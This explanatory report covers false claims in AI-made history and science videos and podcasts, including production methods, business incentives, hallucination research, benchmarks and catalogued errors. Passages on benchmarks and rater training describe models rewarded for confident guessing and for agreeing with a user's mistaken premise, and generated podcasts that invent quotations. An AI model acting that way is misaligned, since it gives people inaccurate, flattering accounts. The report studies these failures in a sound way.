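# False claims in AI-generated educational videos and long narration, and how viewers come to believe them

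## What are AI-made explainer videos and how are they produced?

An AI-made explainer is a video or audio programme that its publisher presents as factual or educational and whose script, voice or pictures come mostly from generative AI, meaning computer models that produce text, speech, images and film on request. Subjects range from medieval winters and Roman brothels to black holes, whales and the letters of the alphabet. These programmes became cheap to make after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave the public access to a language model, a program that writes fluent text by predicting how it should continue. Some of what the programmes state as fact is false. The harm this does depends on whether viewers notice, remember and believe the false claims, but the claims come from how people make the videos.

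People often call bulk output of this kind "AI slop". In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that slop can be strictly defined, but they describe three features that most of it shares: it seems competent but has little substance, it takes almost no effort compared with what the same work once required, and its form suits mass distribution. None of these features concerns accuracy, so a slop video can be entirely correct, and a careful creator can still publish a false video. Surface competence matters here because viewers could once treat clean prose and a confident voice as weak evidence that the speaker knew the subject, since producing them took time and usually some knowledge, but that evidence is now gone.

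### The main formats

The longest programmes are "history for sleep" videos, in which a soft, British-sounding voice talks to people as they fall asleep. Almost all of the videos described in 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* ran past three hours, with titles like "Unusual Medieval Cures for Common Illnesses", and one channel had been streaming its narration around the clock for weeks.

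First-person history clips are much shorter, at about a minute, and show the view of someone who wakes up in a plague town or walks through Pompeii. They have little narration, so most of the history comes from the clothes, buildings and food on screen. Short science films take a few minutes to explain a planet or a cell over generated animation. Nursery-school shorts use songs and cartoons to teach colours, animals and letters to children too young to read.

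In document-grounded podcasts, by contrast, the user supplies the facts. Google introduced them in September 2024 as a feature of NotebookLM, its research tool. The user uploads a text, Google's Gemini model analyses it, and two synthetic hosts discuss it in American accents. Their conversation combines the uploaded text with what Gemini learned in training, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, gave the tool very different documents and found that the podcasts followed the same cheerful template every time. Google presents the feature as a personal study aid, but people began publishing the podcasts for money almost immediately.

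### From topic to upload

Anderson and Niu (2025), in *Making AI-Enhanced Videos*, tallied which production steps creators hand to AI. Their sample was 274 YouTube how-to videos on making videos with AI tools, posted between September 2023 and February 2024. The counts show what creators were teaching each other at that time, but not how many explainers on YouTube were made that way. The tools have also improved a great deal since.

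Production starts with choosing a topic, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Fifteen of the 274 videos used AI to find a subject or a niche. Inception Point AI, an American company that publishes podcasts in bulk, does this systematically. According to The Hollywood Reporter's *5,000 Podcasts. 3,000 Episodes a Week. $1 Cost Per Episode*, its staff use AI to help pick topics from Google and social media trends, and may launch five versions of a show under different titles to see which performs best. The company uses search terms as titles. In Podcast Business Journal's interview *Jeanine Wright*, its chief executive explains that a podcast about whales is called "Whales" because that is what people type.

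Then a language model writes the script, a step covered in 85 of the how-to videos (31%). A short clip needs only a paragraph or two, but six hours of narration at an ordinary speaking pace needs about 50,000 words, the length of a short book. A text-to-speech program then reads the script aloud, a step taught in 93 videos (34%).

Creators most often used AI for pictures. In 167 videos (61%) the creator typed a description and a model generated the image or clip, and in 16 a language model wrote or polished the description first. Other creators animated still images or added a synthetic presenter whose lips follow the script. Nineteen videos showed software that reads the script and picks stock footage to match its words. In all these cases the picture is based on a text, and the process includes no check against the object, person or period described unless someone adds one.

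The remaining steps are assembly, subtitles and upload, and by 2025 a single program could run nearly the whole process. *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire* (Roytburg, 2025) profiles Adavia Davis, whose most lucrative channel publishes six-hour history videos for people to fall asleep to. His partner built software called TubeGen to make them. It combines scripts and visuals from Anthropic's Claude with a voice from the speech company ElevenLabs, and produces a finished video for as little as $60. Pete Kelly, who researches and narrates the YouTube channel History Time himself, told 404 Media that others now do in a day what used to take six months.

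Publishing can be just as mechanical. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that posted identical or near-identical videos on synchronised schedules. Those channels covered war, but the method would work equally well for history videos, and any mistake in a script would appear in every copy.

### Who checks the facts

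A person could catch a false claim in the outline, the script, the match between script and pictures, or the finished programme. It is easiest to fix in the script, where correcting a sentence takes seconds. Correcting it later means generating the voice again and re-cutting the film. Rettberg notes that some podcast services let users edit the transcript before the audio is made. Anderson and Niu counted only uses of AI, so their figures don't measure how many creators read their scripts for errors.

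Inception Point, the producer whose practices are best known, has eight staff and releases about 3,000 episodes a week. A reporter for the news site Indicator listened to 19 of them, totalling 202 minutes. If their average length is typical, a week's output runs to about 530 hours, and each employee would have to listen for 66 hours a week to hear it all, even without looking anything up. Wright says the team does not listen to the great majority of episodes before release. The Hollywood Reporter describes a human outline, a final check and periodic spot checks, which is hard to reconcile with her statement unless the final check involves much less than listening to the whole episode. The Indicator reporter heard groans, randomly repeated words and incomprehensible sentences in the released episodes.

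The company's staff listen to political and news programmes first, and Wright wants a person involved where a show gives health advice. For the rest, TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reports that the company avoids subjects that are tricky for AI and has several language models check one another's output for invented material. This is a sensible way to divide eight people's time, but it means that ordinary educational content, where a wrong date doesn't offend or injure anyone, gets the least human review.

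Sleep videos give a similar impression. In the one that woke the 404 Media reporter, the narrator finished a sentence about Anne Boleyn, let out a long electronic squeal and moved on to the American colonies. It happened an hour and a quarter into a video with 2.3 million views, so the makers either hadn't listened that far before publishing or didn't think the squeal was worth fixing.

### Why the business gives little reason to check

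Advertising pays for most of this, and the income depends on views. Davis told Fortune that his channels average two million views a day, bring in $40,000 to $60,000 a month, and cost about $6,500 a month to run. Fortune saw payout records consistent with roughly $700,000 a year, which makes his case better documented than most. Such figures still warrant some caution, because people also sell advice on getting rich with AI, and Davis himself sells an online course. *Monetizing Generative AI* (Niu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 377 videos that teach viewers how to earn from AI content, lists unverifiable income claims among the genre's problems.

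Paying someone ten dollars an hour just to listen to all six hours of the $60 video would double its cost, before any research to check its claims. An expert would cost many times more. No one in these accounts can point to any money earned from accuracy. Davis says watch time determines his pay, and he designs his videos for it. In short clips he has even misspelled words on purpose so that viewers would stop and write a comment to correct him, which means an error that viewers notice can earn money.

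The economics also depend on volume. An Inception Point episode costs a dollar or less and turns a profit, excluding overheads, once about 20 people have heard it. Returns on video platforms are less predictable, and *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes creators who mass-produce videos in the hope that a few will go viral. Checking a video leaves these creators less time to make others.

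Competition has the same effect. Davis says he turned to AI because rivals were uploading more than he was while he waited for a scriptwriter. After he posted a film showing how he made his sleep videos, scores of imitators appeared within days. He also describes a carefully made Second World War channel, apparently run by a student, that released a new video every other day. A media company noticed the niche and began uploading three videos a day. He estimates that such a video costs about $110, so matching the company's pace would cost more than $300 a day. These are one man's recollections, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

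Platforms both encourage and restrict AI slop. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that they pay for it through their creator programmes and build AI video tools of their own, such as Google's Veo 3 inside YouTube Shorts. But YouTube also tightened its guidelines on "mass-produced and repetitious content" in July 2025, and in January 2026 it terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Google researchers have since described a detection system that removed 130,000 channels in six months, as reported in Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. These figures give some idea of the scale of bulk publishing but less of how common errors are, since the July guideline concerns repetition and mass production, and an original video can still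 contain false claims.

### How the videos reach people who did not choose them

Autoplay had put on the video whose narrator squealed at three in the morning, and the 404 Media reporter had never seen the channel before. YouTube's *Autoplay videos* explains that the feature starts another related video when one ends. According to the early 2025 version of that help page, autoplay was on by default for adults and off for users aged 13 to 17. SlashGear's *This Hidden Setting Allows You To Disable YouTube's Autoplay Feature* reports that it stops after four hours without activity on Wi-Fi and after 30 minutes on a mobile network. A two-hour video that nobody selected could therefore play to the end while someone sleeps at home.

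The next evening, the reporter's homepage was full of videos from the same channel and others like it. Recommendation systems infer what users want from what they do, and *Defective, Amplified, Contested* notes that a like or a share on an AI-made post counts as interest in more of them. In this case, the system presumably counted playing time as interest, even though the reporter was asleep.

It is not known how often people come across AI-made explainers in this way. The widely repeated claim that a fifth of what YouTube shows new users is slop comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. Kapwing opened a new account in October 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts were AI-generated. The test covered only one account and only short videos, and many of the biggest channels in the report feature monkeys, cute pets or cartoon characters and are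 not presented as educational.

### Hallucination, accuracy and faithfulness

Three terms describe what can be wrong with a statement in such a programme. The first, factual accuracy, is whether the statement is true. "Anne Boleyn was beheaded in 1536" is accurate, but it would be inaccurate if the year were given as 1546.

A statement is faithful if the document it is supposed to report supports it. Rettberg gave NotebookLM the papers of a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, a publicly funded Norwegian university. The hosts of the generated podcast brought in the tuition-based budget model of American universities, which was unfaithful to the papers and inaccurate about Bergen. They also added background on a "crisis in the humanities", which may be true but is unfaithful because it did not come from the papers. Faithful statements can also be false. Another of Rettberg's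 documents was an 1817 edition of a chemistry textbook by Jane Marcet, written when many chemists thought heat was a substance called caloric. A podcast that presented this theory as current science would be faithful to the book but false.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by an AI model that is false or has no support in its source. For example, Rettberg generated 20 podcasts from a PDF of a single blank page. In one of them, a host told an invented story about being so absorbed in her phone that she walked past a friend.

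### Four sources of falsehood

A false claim in a finished explainer can have different origins, which call for different remedies. One is hallucination by the model that wrote the script. For example, the script might cite a chronicler who never lived or give a precise death toll that no record contains. A viewer who looked up the claim would find nothing about it, or at least nothing older than the video.

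Web myths are a different kind of error, because the model repeats something that people were already getting wrong, such as the Vikings' horned helmets, and a quick search may well seem to confirm it. This is the main complaint of Kelly, who works from academic books and journals. He told 404 Media that the AI videos recycle what is on the internet and present a very simplified past. Kelly competes with these channels and gave an impression rather than a count, but his explanation is plausible. Language models that check one another may also miss these myths, since models that learned from the same web pages may agree on them.

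In other cases the picture is wrong even though the script is right. The narrator correctly describes a peasant's supper in 1350 while the screen shows a bowl of potatoes, a plant no European had yet seen. A reviewer who reads only the script will miss this error. Kelly says the visuals in such videos are often "completely inaccurate".

The last source of false claims is a user who wants them. In August 2026, the Chinese news programme 经视直播 reported in *5分钟就能用AI生成1条伪史视频 赛博伪史乱象该管管了* (2026) on clips claiming that the ancestors of the Chinese were gods from the moon, that a mythical mountain once joined the moon to the earth, and that Westerners descend from sheep-people. Its reporter made one with AI in no more than five minutes. Most of the clips carried an AI label, but many viewers still believed them. A fact-checker in the production chain would not help here, because the model wrote what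 its user asked for.

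## How do false claims get into the script and the pictures?

Language models write some false sentences into history scripts, even though most users want accurate ones. A model learns which words tend to follow which, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. For example, after training on thousands of biographies, a model has learned that "She was born on" continues with a day and a month. It can finish that sentence just as smoothly for someone whose birthday never appeared in its training data.

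*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

Their explanation begins with an easier task than writing. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors, which a program only has to sort. Any language model can do this: count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly. Leaving out two correction terms, the result is

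rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities agree overall with its training text. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong answers for each right one, and basic training tends to bring about the second.

A model can easily sort correct statements from incorrect ones when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. No pattern connects a person with a birthday, so the model must have seen the birthday in its training text. To estimate how many such facts the model is missing, the paper uses a method from Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that occur exactly once as the chance that the next one will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once probably has more species to find. By the same method, if 20% of the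 birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only basic training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It is likely to get Einstein's birthday right because many texts mention it, but it may get a minor official's wrong if the date appears in only one obituary.

A long history video needs many facts of the second kind, such as what a ditch-digger earned in a particular town or which abbot complained about the beer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models did worse on the real ones, because they often guessed about those but declined to answer about the invented ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to make an answer seem possible, but too little for the model to get it right.

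The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so models also learn myths, such as the Vikings' horned helmets, in addition to making the errors that the theorem predicts. Later training removes some of the common misconceptions.

### Why guessing survives later training

After basic training, developers refine a model with further examples and rewards, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage it to keep guessing. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, the tests companies use to compare their models, and found that nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose eight points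 on average, and a model would score better by answering only when it was more than 90% sure. They propose stating such penalties in the test instructions.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which adds to the problem because raters tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to a review of the causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). This probably matters for explainers, since a creator often starts from a title. A request for a script on "why medieval people never washed" already contains the mistake, and a model trained this way may write a three-hour script that supports it.

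Researchers disagree on whether hallucination is inevitable. The same review describes a 2024 proof by Xu and co-authors that no language model can be free of it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and responded "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because the second system avoids hallucinating by refusing most questions. Refusing is awkward in a script, though, because someone who has ordered six hours of narration doesn't want only the two hours that reliable material can fill.

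The instructions for some products even require the kind of detail that a model is likely to invent. When Rettberg fed NotebookLM a blank page, one of the podcasts it produced accidentally read out part of its instructions, which called for "at least one specific detail or quote" that listeners would find memorable or surprising. Although the page contained no quotations, a host in another podcast made from it gave one: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." Rettberg searched the web and the books on archive.org but could not find it.

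### How accurate current models are

Published error rates run from below 1% to above 60%, largely because the tests measure different things. LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, is at the low end. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% on that test for OpenAI's GPT-5 models without web search. Aigazine, a news site, reports OpenAI figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.8% of its claims were wrong, though 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

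*HalluHard* is at the high end. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Outside programming, the model had to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge fetched the sources and checked the claims against them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60% of claims without web search and 30% with it. A true claim counts as a failure if the cited source doesn't contain it, so the share of false claims may be lower.

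For explainer videos, the kind of error matters more than the percentage. On the research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's bad references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of claims the source still did not support what the model said. In a history script, the equivalent error is an invented detail attributed to a real chronicle. A viewer who looks up the chronicle will find that it exists and may well check no further.

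Models have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but by only about 30% on the other two sets of prompts. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer errors again, on conversations in which users had complained of a mistake. OpenAI chose all these prompts because they were hard, so the results show the direction of change but are weak evidence of how often errors occur in everyday use.

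Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports a model's accuracy separately from its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. On the AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

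None of these tests involves writing a three-hour history script, and a creator may be using an older or cheaper model than the top-scoring ones. For a well-known subject and a current model, an error rate of 1% or less per claim seems plausible, but the rate could be several times higher for obscure subjects.

### What length does to a small error rate

This illustrative calculation uses round numbers that nobody has measured in real videos. Three hours of narration at 150 words a minute is 27,000 words. At one checkable claim per 20 words, the script contains 1,350 claims. If 2% of them are false, the viewer hears 27 false claims.

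Suppose also that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. The chance that all 1,350 are true is then 0.98 multiplied by itself 1,350 times, or about 1 in 700 billion. A one-minute clip with the same error rate makes seven or eight claims and has about an 86% chance of containing no error at all. Better models help the long video less than one might hope:

| Share of claims that are false | False claims in three hours | Chance of none, if errors are independent |
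|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27 | 1 in 700 billion |
| 1% | 13.5 | 1 in 780,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.35 | 26% |
| 0.05% | 0.7 | 51% |

So a model would have to get about 1,950 claims right for every one it got wrong to have an even chance of writing a three-hour script with no false claims.

The weakest of these assumptions is that errors are independent. A model writes each new passage based partly on its earlier text, so it builds on its own mistakes. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Rettberg saw a similar pattern in the podcast about her faculty's board papers. The hosts began by saying they had redacted the university's name, although the papers were public, and then talked as if they were revealing secrets.

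Clustering leaves the average at 27 errors per video but spreads them less evenly, so more videos have none and more have very many. If errors came in bunches of nine, for example, each video would average three bunches. About 5% of videos would then have no errors, compared with 1 in 700 billion without clustering, but the other 95% would still have some.

The flat 2% is also doubtful, because the error rate may rise as the video goes on. A script about Anne Boleyn can begin with facts found in every biography, but after an hour it has used most of them, and the model must repeat itself or turn to less familiar material. The number of claims per minute also varies. A minute of narration about rain falling on thatch contains almost nothing that anyone could check, while a list of kings and dates makes a claim every few words. The calculation also counts a date that is off by a year the same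 as an invented plague, and it assumes that nobody corrects the script.

### Podcasts that go beyond their documents

Giving a model a source document should reduce false claims, since the model has less need to guess. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) is the largest test of this for podcasts. It used about 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Several language models turned these into conversations between a host who asks questions and an expert who answers, writing one turn at a time.

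GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored every turn from 1 to 5. A 5 means the document explicitly supports everything in the turn, a 3 means the turn mixes supported and unsupported material, and a 1 means the turn contradicts the document or is unrelated to it. GPT-4o's own transcripts had the highest average, 3.89, followed by those of Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 3.75. Two larger open models did about as well as Qwen2.5-32B, and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B came last of the five at 3.55. Across all models, transcripts based on academic papers had the lowest average, 3.38, and those based on policy reports had the highest, 4.05.

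GPT-4o was scoring its own transcripts and may have favoured them. The researchers repeated part of the scoring with Qwen2.5-72B as judge, and it too rated GPT-4o's transcripts above its own, which makes favouritism unlikely. They also paid ten students to score 328 turns from 30 of the documents. The students agreed with one another reasonably well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 for the best of the older automatic measures. A correlation of 0.63 is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of documents, but it leaves a lot of room for error on any single turn.

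These averages measure faithfulness to the source, not how many false statements a listener would hear. The paper gives the example of a NotebookLM podcast about "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of that paper's legacy, which is true but unfaithful because ChatGPT came out five years later. Conversational filler also lowers the score. In another example, the host remarks that understanding human impacts on the environment is a critical topic these days, which is harmless but isn't in the coursework handout being discussed.

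Listeners have trouble telling true background from false because the two sound alike. The remark about ChatGPT and the claim that a Norwegian university depends on tuition fees both came from the model's general knowledge, but the hosts presented them as part of the document's content.

Dutta and colleagues also built a repair method called catch-n-repair. They had a large model write podcasts with plausible additions from outside the documents and score the results. This gave them about 27,000 labelled turns, which they used to train a much smaller model to tell faithful turns from unfaithful ones. The small model checks each new turn as the podcast is being written. If it flags one, the writing model must rewrite that turn, using only facts stated in the document, before the conversation continues, so that later turns build on the corrected version.

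On 40 held-out test documents, faithfulness scores rose by about 5% for the five familiar domains and about 10% for unfamiliar ones such as exam evaluations. GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 in the familiar domains and from 4.0 to 4.4 in the others. The repaired podcasts covered nearly as much of their documents as before. The gains are modest and were probably limited by the detector, whose F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 67% on unfaithful turns and 80% on faithful ones. Language models, rather than the students, judged the improvement, because the students had scored only unrepaired turns.

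Making a podcast more faithful to its source would not always make it more accurate. Marcet's chemistry book describes heat as a substance. If a host discussing the book added that this is wrong, a repair method that worked perfectly would remove the correction because it isn't in the book.

The models in this study are old, and current ones probably stay closer to their documents, but they may still have trouble with long ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about people and things that did not appear in the supplied text. With about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), 7 of 35 models invented answers less than 10% of the time, and the best did so 1.2% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long book, none of the models tested stayed below 10%. Telling a model to include a surprising quotation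 is like asking it one of these questions if the document has no such quotation.

### How pictures acquire anachronisms

A narrator can say that a peasant ate his supper without describing the food, but a picture of the scene has to show specific food, as well as the bowl, the table, the clothes and the light from the window. The image model fills in whatever the description leaves out, and it has no way to mark those details as unknown.

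*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) tested which details image models fill in when a prompt leaves them out. The study asked three models for pictures of "a person" doing each of 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music, in each of ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. Each model made ten images per request, for a total of 30,000. A language model listed objects that would be out of place in each scene, and the study used votes from three other programs that can interpret images to determine whether those objects were there.

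Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20% of its 19th-century images and 25% of those set in the 1930s. The examples include headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. Here the activity in the prompt seems to affect the image more than the date does. Most pictures of people listening to music in the training data presumably show modern people with modern equipment, so adding "in the 18th century" changes the clothes and decor but leaves the headphones.

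Another kind of error comes from how video models depict historical periods. Roland Meyer, a professor of digital cultures in Zurich, explained it in a November 2025 interview with Der Spiegel, summarised in DIZH's *AI-generated history videos*. The models learn from feature films and computer games as well as historical recordings, so they reproduce how people imagine an era. A video of a gladiator's morning will therefore draw heavily on Hollywood films. Meyer gives no measurements, but the image study offers some support for his explanation. When the prompt didn't specify a style, one model made 93% of its 17th-century pictures look like engravings, and all three made most of their 1930s pictures black and white. When the researchers asked the first model for photographic realism, 83% of its 17th-century pictures still looked like engravings.

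The anachronism figures could be too high or too low. Members of the public checked 1,800 of the Stable Diffusion 3 images, and the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 75% of the time. The method also looks mainly for conspicuous objects, such as headphones on a Georgian gentleman. Both the software and an ordinary viewer could miss a potato in a medieval bowl or a sleeve in a style fifty years too late, which are the errors one would expect from a model trained on costume dramas. All three image models are several generations old, and newer ones may well put fewer laptops in scenes set in the 1930s. But they still learn from films and games, so the subtler errors are likely to last longer.

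Even recent video models still make mistakes when they put text in the picture. *VTR-Bench* (October 2026) tested 11 of them on showing specified text on screen. The best had a word error rate of 0.25, or about one wrong, missing or extra word for every four requested. If a creator asks a video model for a labelled map or a diagram of a cell, some of the labels are therefore likely to be wrong. Creators can avoid this by adding the labels afterwards in an editing program, which shows the words exactly as typed.

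## What errors have been found in AI-narrated history and science?

People have documented more errors in the pictures of AI-made explainers than in the narration. That may only be because errors in pictures are easier to spot, since a historian can see a wrong object at a glance but may have to look up a spoken claim.

### Pictures of the past

In early 2025, first-person clips of people waking up in past centuries went viral on TikTok, and four historians commented on some of them in the BBC's *'Amateur and dangerous'*. One clip with 53 million views was set in a town during the Black Death. Amy Boyington pointed out that the houses had large glazed windows and the town had a train track, about five centuries too early.

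Hannah Platts, a historian and archaeologist, found several mistakes in a clip about Pompeii. It showed lava spewing from Vesuvius at the start of the eruption, although an eyewitness, Pliny the Younger, described a different beginning. It also showed residents with pepper mills and stemmed wine glasses, sitting on chairs to eat instead of reclining. Their bread was a modern roll, even though the creator could have copied one of the carbonised loaves that survive from the period.

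The image model probably took these details from modern life and films. A clip set on the day of the Chernobyl explosion had a different problem. Barbara Keys, a historian at Durham University, noticed that its reactor was based on images from after the disaster, which made Soviet technology look much worse than it was. Authentic photographs seem to have caused this error, so training a model on more of them wouldn't necessarily help.

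The creators of these clips check their work before publishing it, but they can miss errors they don't know enough to recognize. Dan, who made the Pompeii clip, told the BBC that he reads about each period and describes every detail to the AI, because otherwise it makes random things. He regards the results as artistic interpretations that evoke the feeling of a time. Hogne, who made the plague clip, researches with ChatGPT and spends eight hours on each video, but he missed the railway in that one. He says he is not a history expert and doesn't always see the errors.

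Videos made with newer models seem to contain subtler mistakes. In *Chloe VS History*, an AI-generated young woman visits the past, and her accounts drew millions of views within a few months. Fake History Hunter's *AI review* (2026), by a blogger who corrects historical myths, covers a few of the roughly 30 videos. In London in 1348, Chloe meets a plague doctor in a beaked mask, but that costume dates from the 17th century and was rare even then. The scene repeats a web myth, since many people already believe that medieval doctors dressed this way. At the Tudor court, the cutlery is wrong and one dish may contain potatoes.

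Some of the blogger's other objections are about how common things were. A loose pig bumps into Chloe in Tudor London, which had strict laws against letting pigs wander, though the blogger concedes that such laws suggest pigs sometimes did. A viewer who sees a loose pig, constant mud and only brown rags gets a false impression of the city, even though each could have been there. The blogger also praises the scenes of people having fun and the research visible in some of the pictures. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* adds that the scripts are also AI-generated, and quotes the creator, Jonathan Laramy, complaining about rivals whose videos have mistakes "left, right, and center".

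Professional producers have made similar mistakes. In early 2026, Time magazine's studio released *On This Day… 1776*, an AI-generated series about the American Revolution from the film director Darren Aronofsky. Inverse noticed George Washington walking out of a house with what looked like modern door hinges and vinyl siding. On a copy of Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, the word "America" turned into something like "Aamerledd", and PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026) also found illegible text on the pamphlet. Inverse found inaccuracies in the dialogue as well, which people, not AI, wrote.

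A picture can also mislead when every object in it is correct. Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, describes an AI-generated scene from the German public broadcaster ZDF in which men in capes and three-cornered hats plot rebellion in a smoky Boston tavern in 1773. The scene looks plausible, but Warkus argues that such scenes show more about popular culture than about the events. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer says in DW's *Fact check* (2026) that showing a scene one way excludes other equally possible versions. This problem is older than AI, and one reader replied to Warkus that producers used to film such scenes with underpaid amateur actors.

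Most of these errors are small, and a viewer who believes the Romans had pepper mills suffers little harm. Others change the meaning of an event. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) describes still images from a Facebook "history" page. One shows Nancy Green as white, though she was a Black woman born into slavery who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes. Another, captioned as the liberation of Auschwitz, shows well-fed prisoners in good clothes.

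Articles that list these errors also need checking. DW's article says that no authentic footage exists of American marines raising the flag on Iwo Jima in 1945, but a Marine cameraman, Bill Genaust, filmed it in colour. The BBC's article dates the Chernobyl explosion to 6 April 1986, but it happened on the 26th. Neither mistake affects the criticism of the videos, but a reader would have no reason to suspect either one.

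### What narrators get wrong

The best-known report on long narration gives little evidence about specific claims. The video that woke 404 Media's reporter with its squealing came from the channel Sleepless Historian. The channel had an audience of more than 600,000, according to dev.ua's *AI invents history on YouTube*. Going by its title, the video was about how medieval peasants survived the coldest nights.

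The squeal was a fault in the synthetic voice, not a false claim, and the sentences around it contain almost nothing to check. In one, Anne Boleyn wins "a kind of immortality", and in the next the American colonies simmer like a pot over a fire. Pete Kelly, the History Time narrator, criticized the whole genre for web myths and picture errors, not this video specifically.

Specific false claims are easier to find in short videos about Jonestown. It was the Guyana settlement of an American religious group led by Jim Jones, and most of the 918 victims of a mass killing and suicide died there in November 1978. Cole Waterman, a crime reporter who has transcribed FBI records on the case, spent weeks watching the videos for San Diego State University's *Jonestown Tragedy Deluged in AI Slop*. He counted at least 143 versions on YouTube by 31 May 2026, most of them about a minute long and some identical.

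These videos combine several kinds of error. The narrators repeat the common web myth that the poisoned drink was Kool-Aid, when it was a rival brand called Flavor Aid. They also say that guards hunted down and executed residents who fled into the jungle, which Waterman calls erroneous. The model could have hallucinated this claim or picked it up from a lurid retelling. The pictures show Jones, who was white, as Black, Latino or Asian in different videos, and one shows him standing and raging with a bullet hole in his forehead.

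Waterman writes that the information has at best a 50-50 chance of being accurate, but he is expressing disgust, not reporting a count. He also reports that most of the 143 videos had views in the single or low double digits, so together they probably reached far fewer people than the one plague clip with the train track. The number of false videos is therefore a poor guide to how many people see them.

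### An audit of biochemistry videos

The closest thing to a systematic audit is *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos* (Jones, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran ten searches on topics that medical students find difficult, such as "how do enzymes work", and removed duplicates and irrelevant results. This left 814 videos from YouTube and 268 from TikTok. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each and flagged those with signs of AI, then three reviewers watched the flagged videos in full. The researchers classed 57 of the 1,082 videos (5.3%) as AI slop, which they define as mostly AI-made material with little apparent human care for its accuracy or usefulness.

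Two faculty members catalogued the errors in these videos and in six others they found separately. A few were absurd, such as the statement that biochemistry "allows the sun to rise and set", but most were subtle. For example, one narrator spoke of "primary", "secondary", "tertiary" and "quaternary proteins" as if they were types of protein, when the words refer to levels of structure within a protein.

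The narrator of another video said that adding more enzyme, a protein that speeds up chemical reactions in the body, makes a reaction faster only up to a limit. This is wrong in nearly all real conditions, because the substrate, the substance the enzyme works on, is far more plentiful than the enzyme, so adding enzyme keeps speeding up the reaction. The limit applies to adding substrate, which makes no difference once all the enzyme is occupied. A student who believed the video would remember a graph of the right shape with the wrong label on one axis, and would probably feel that they had understood it.

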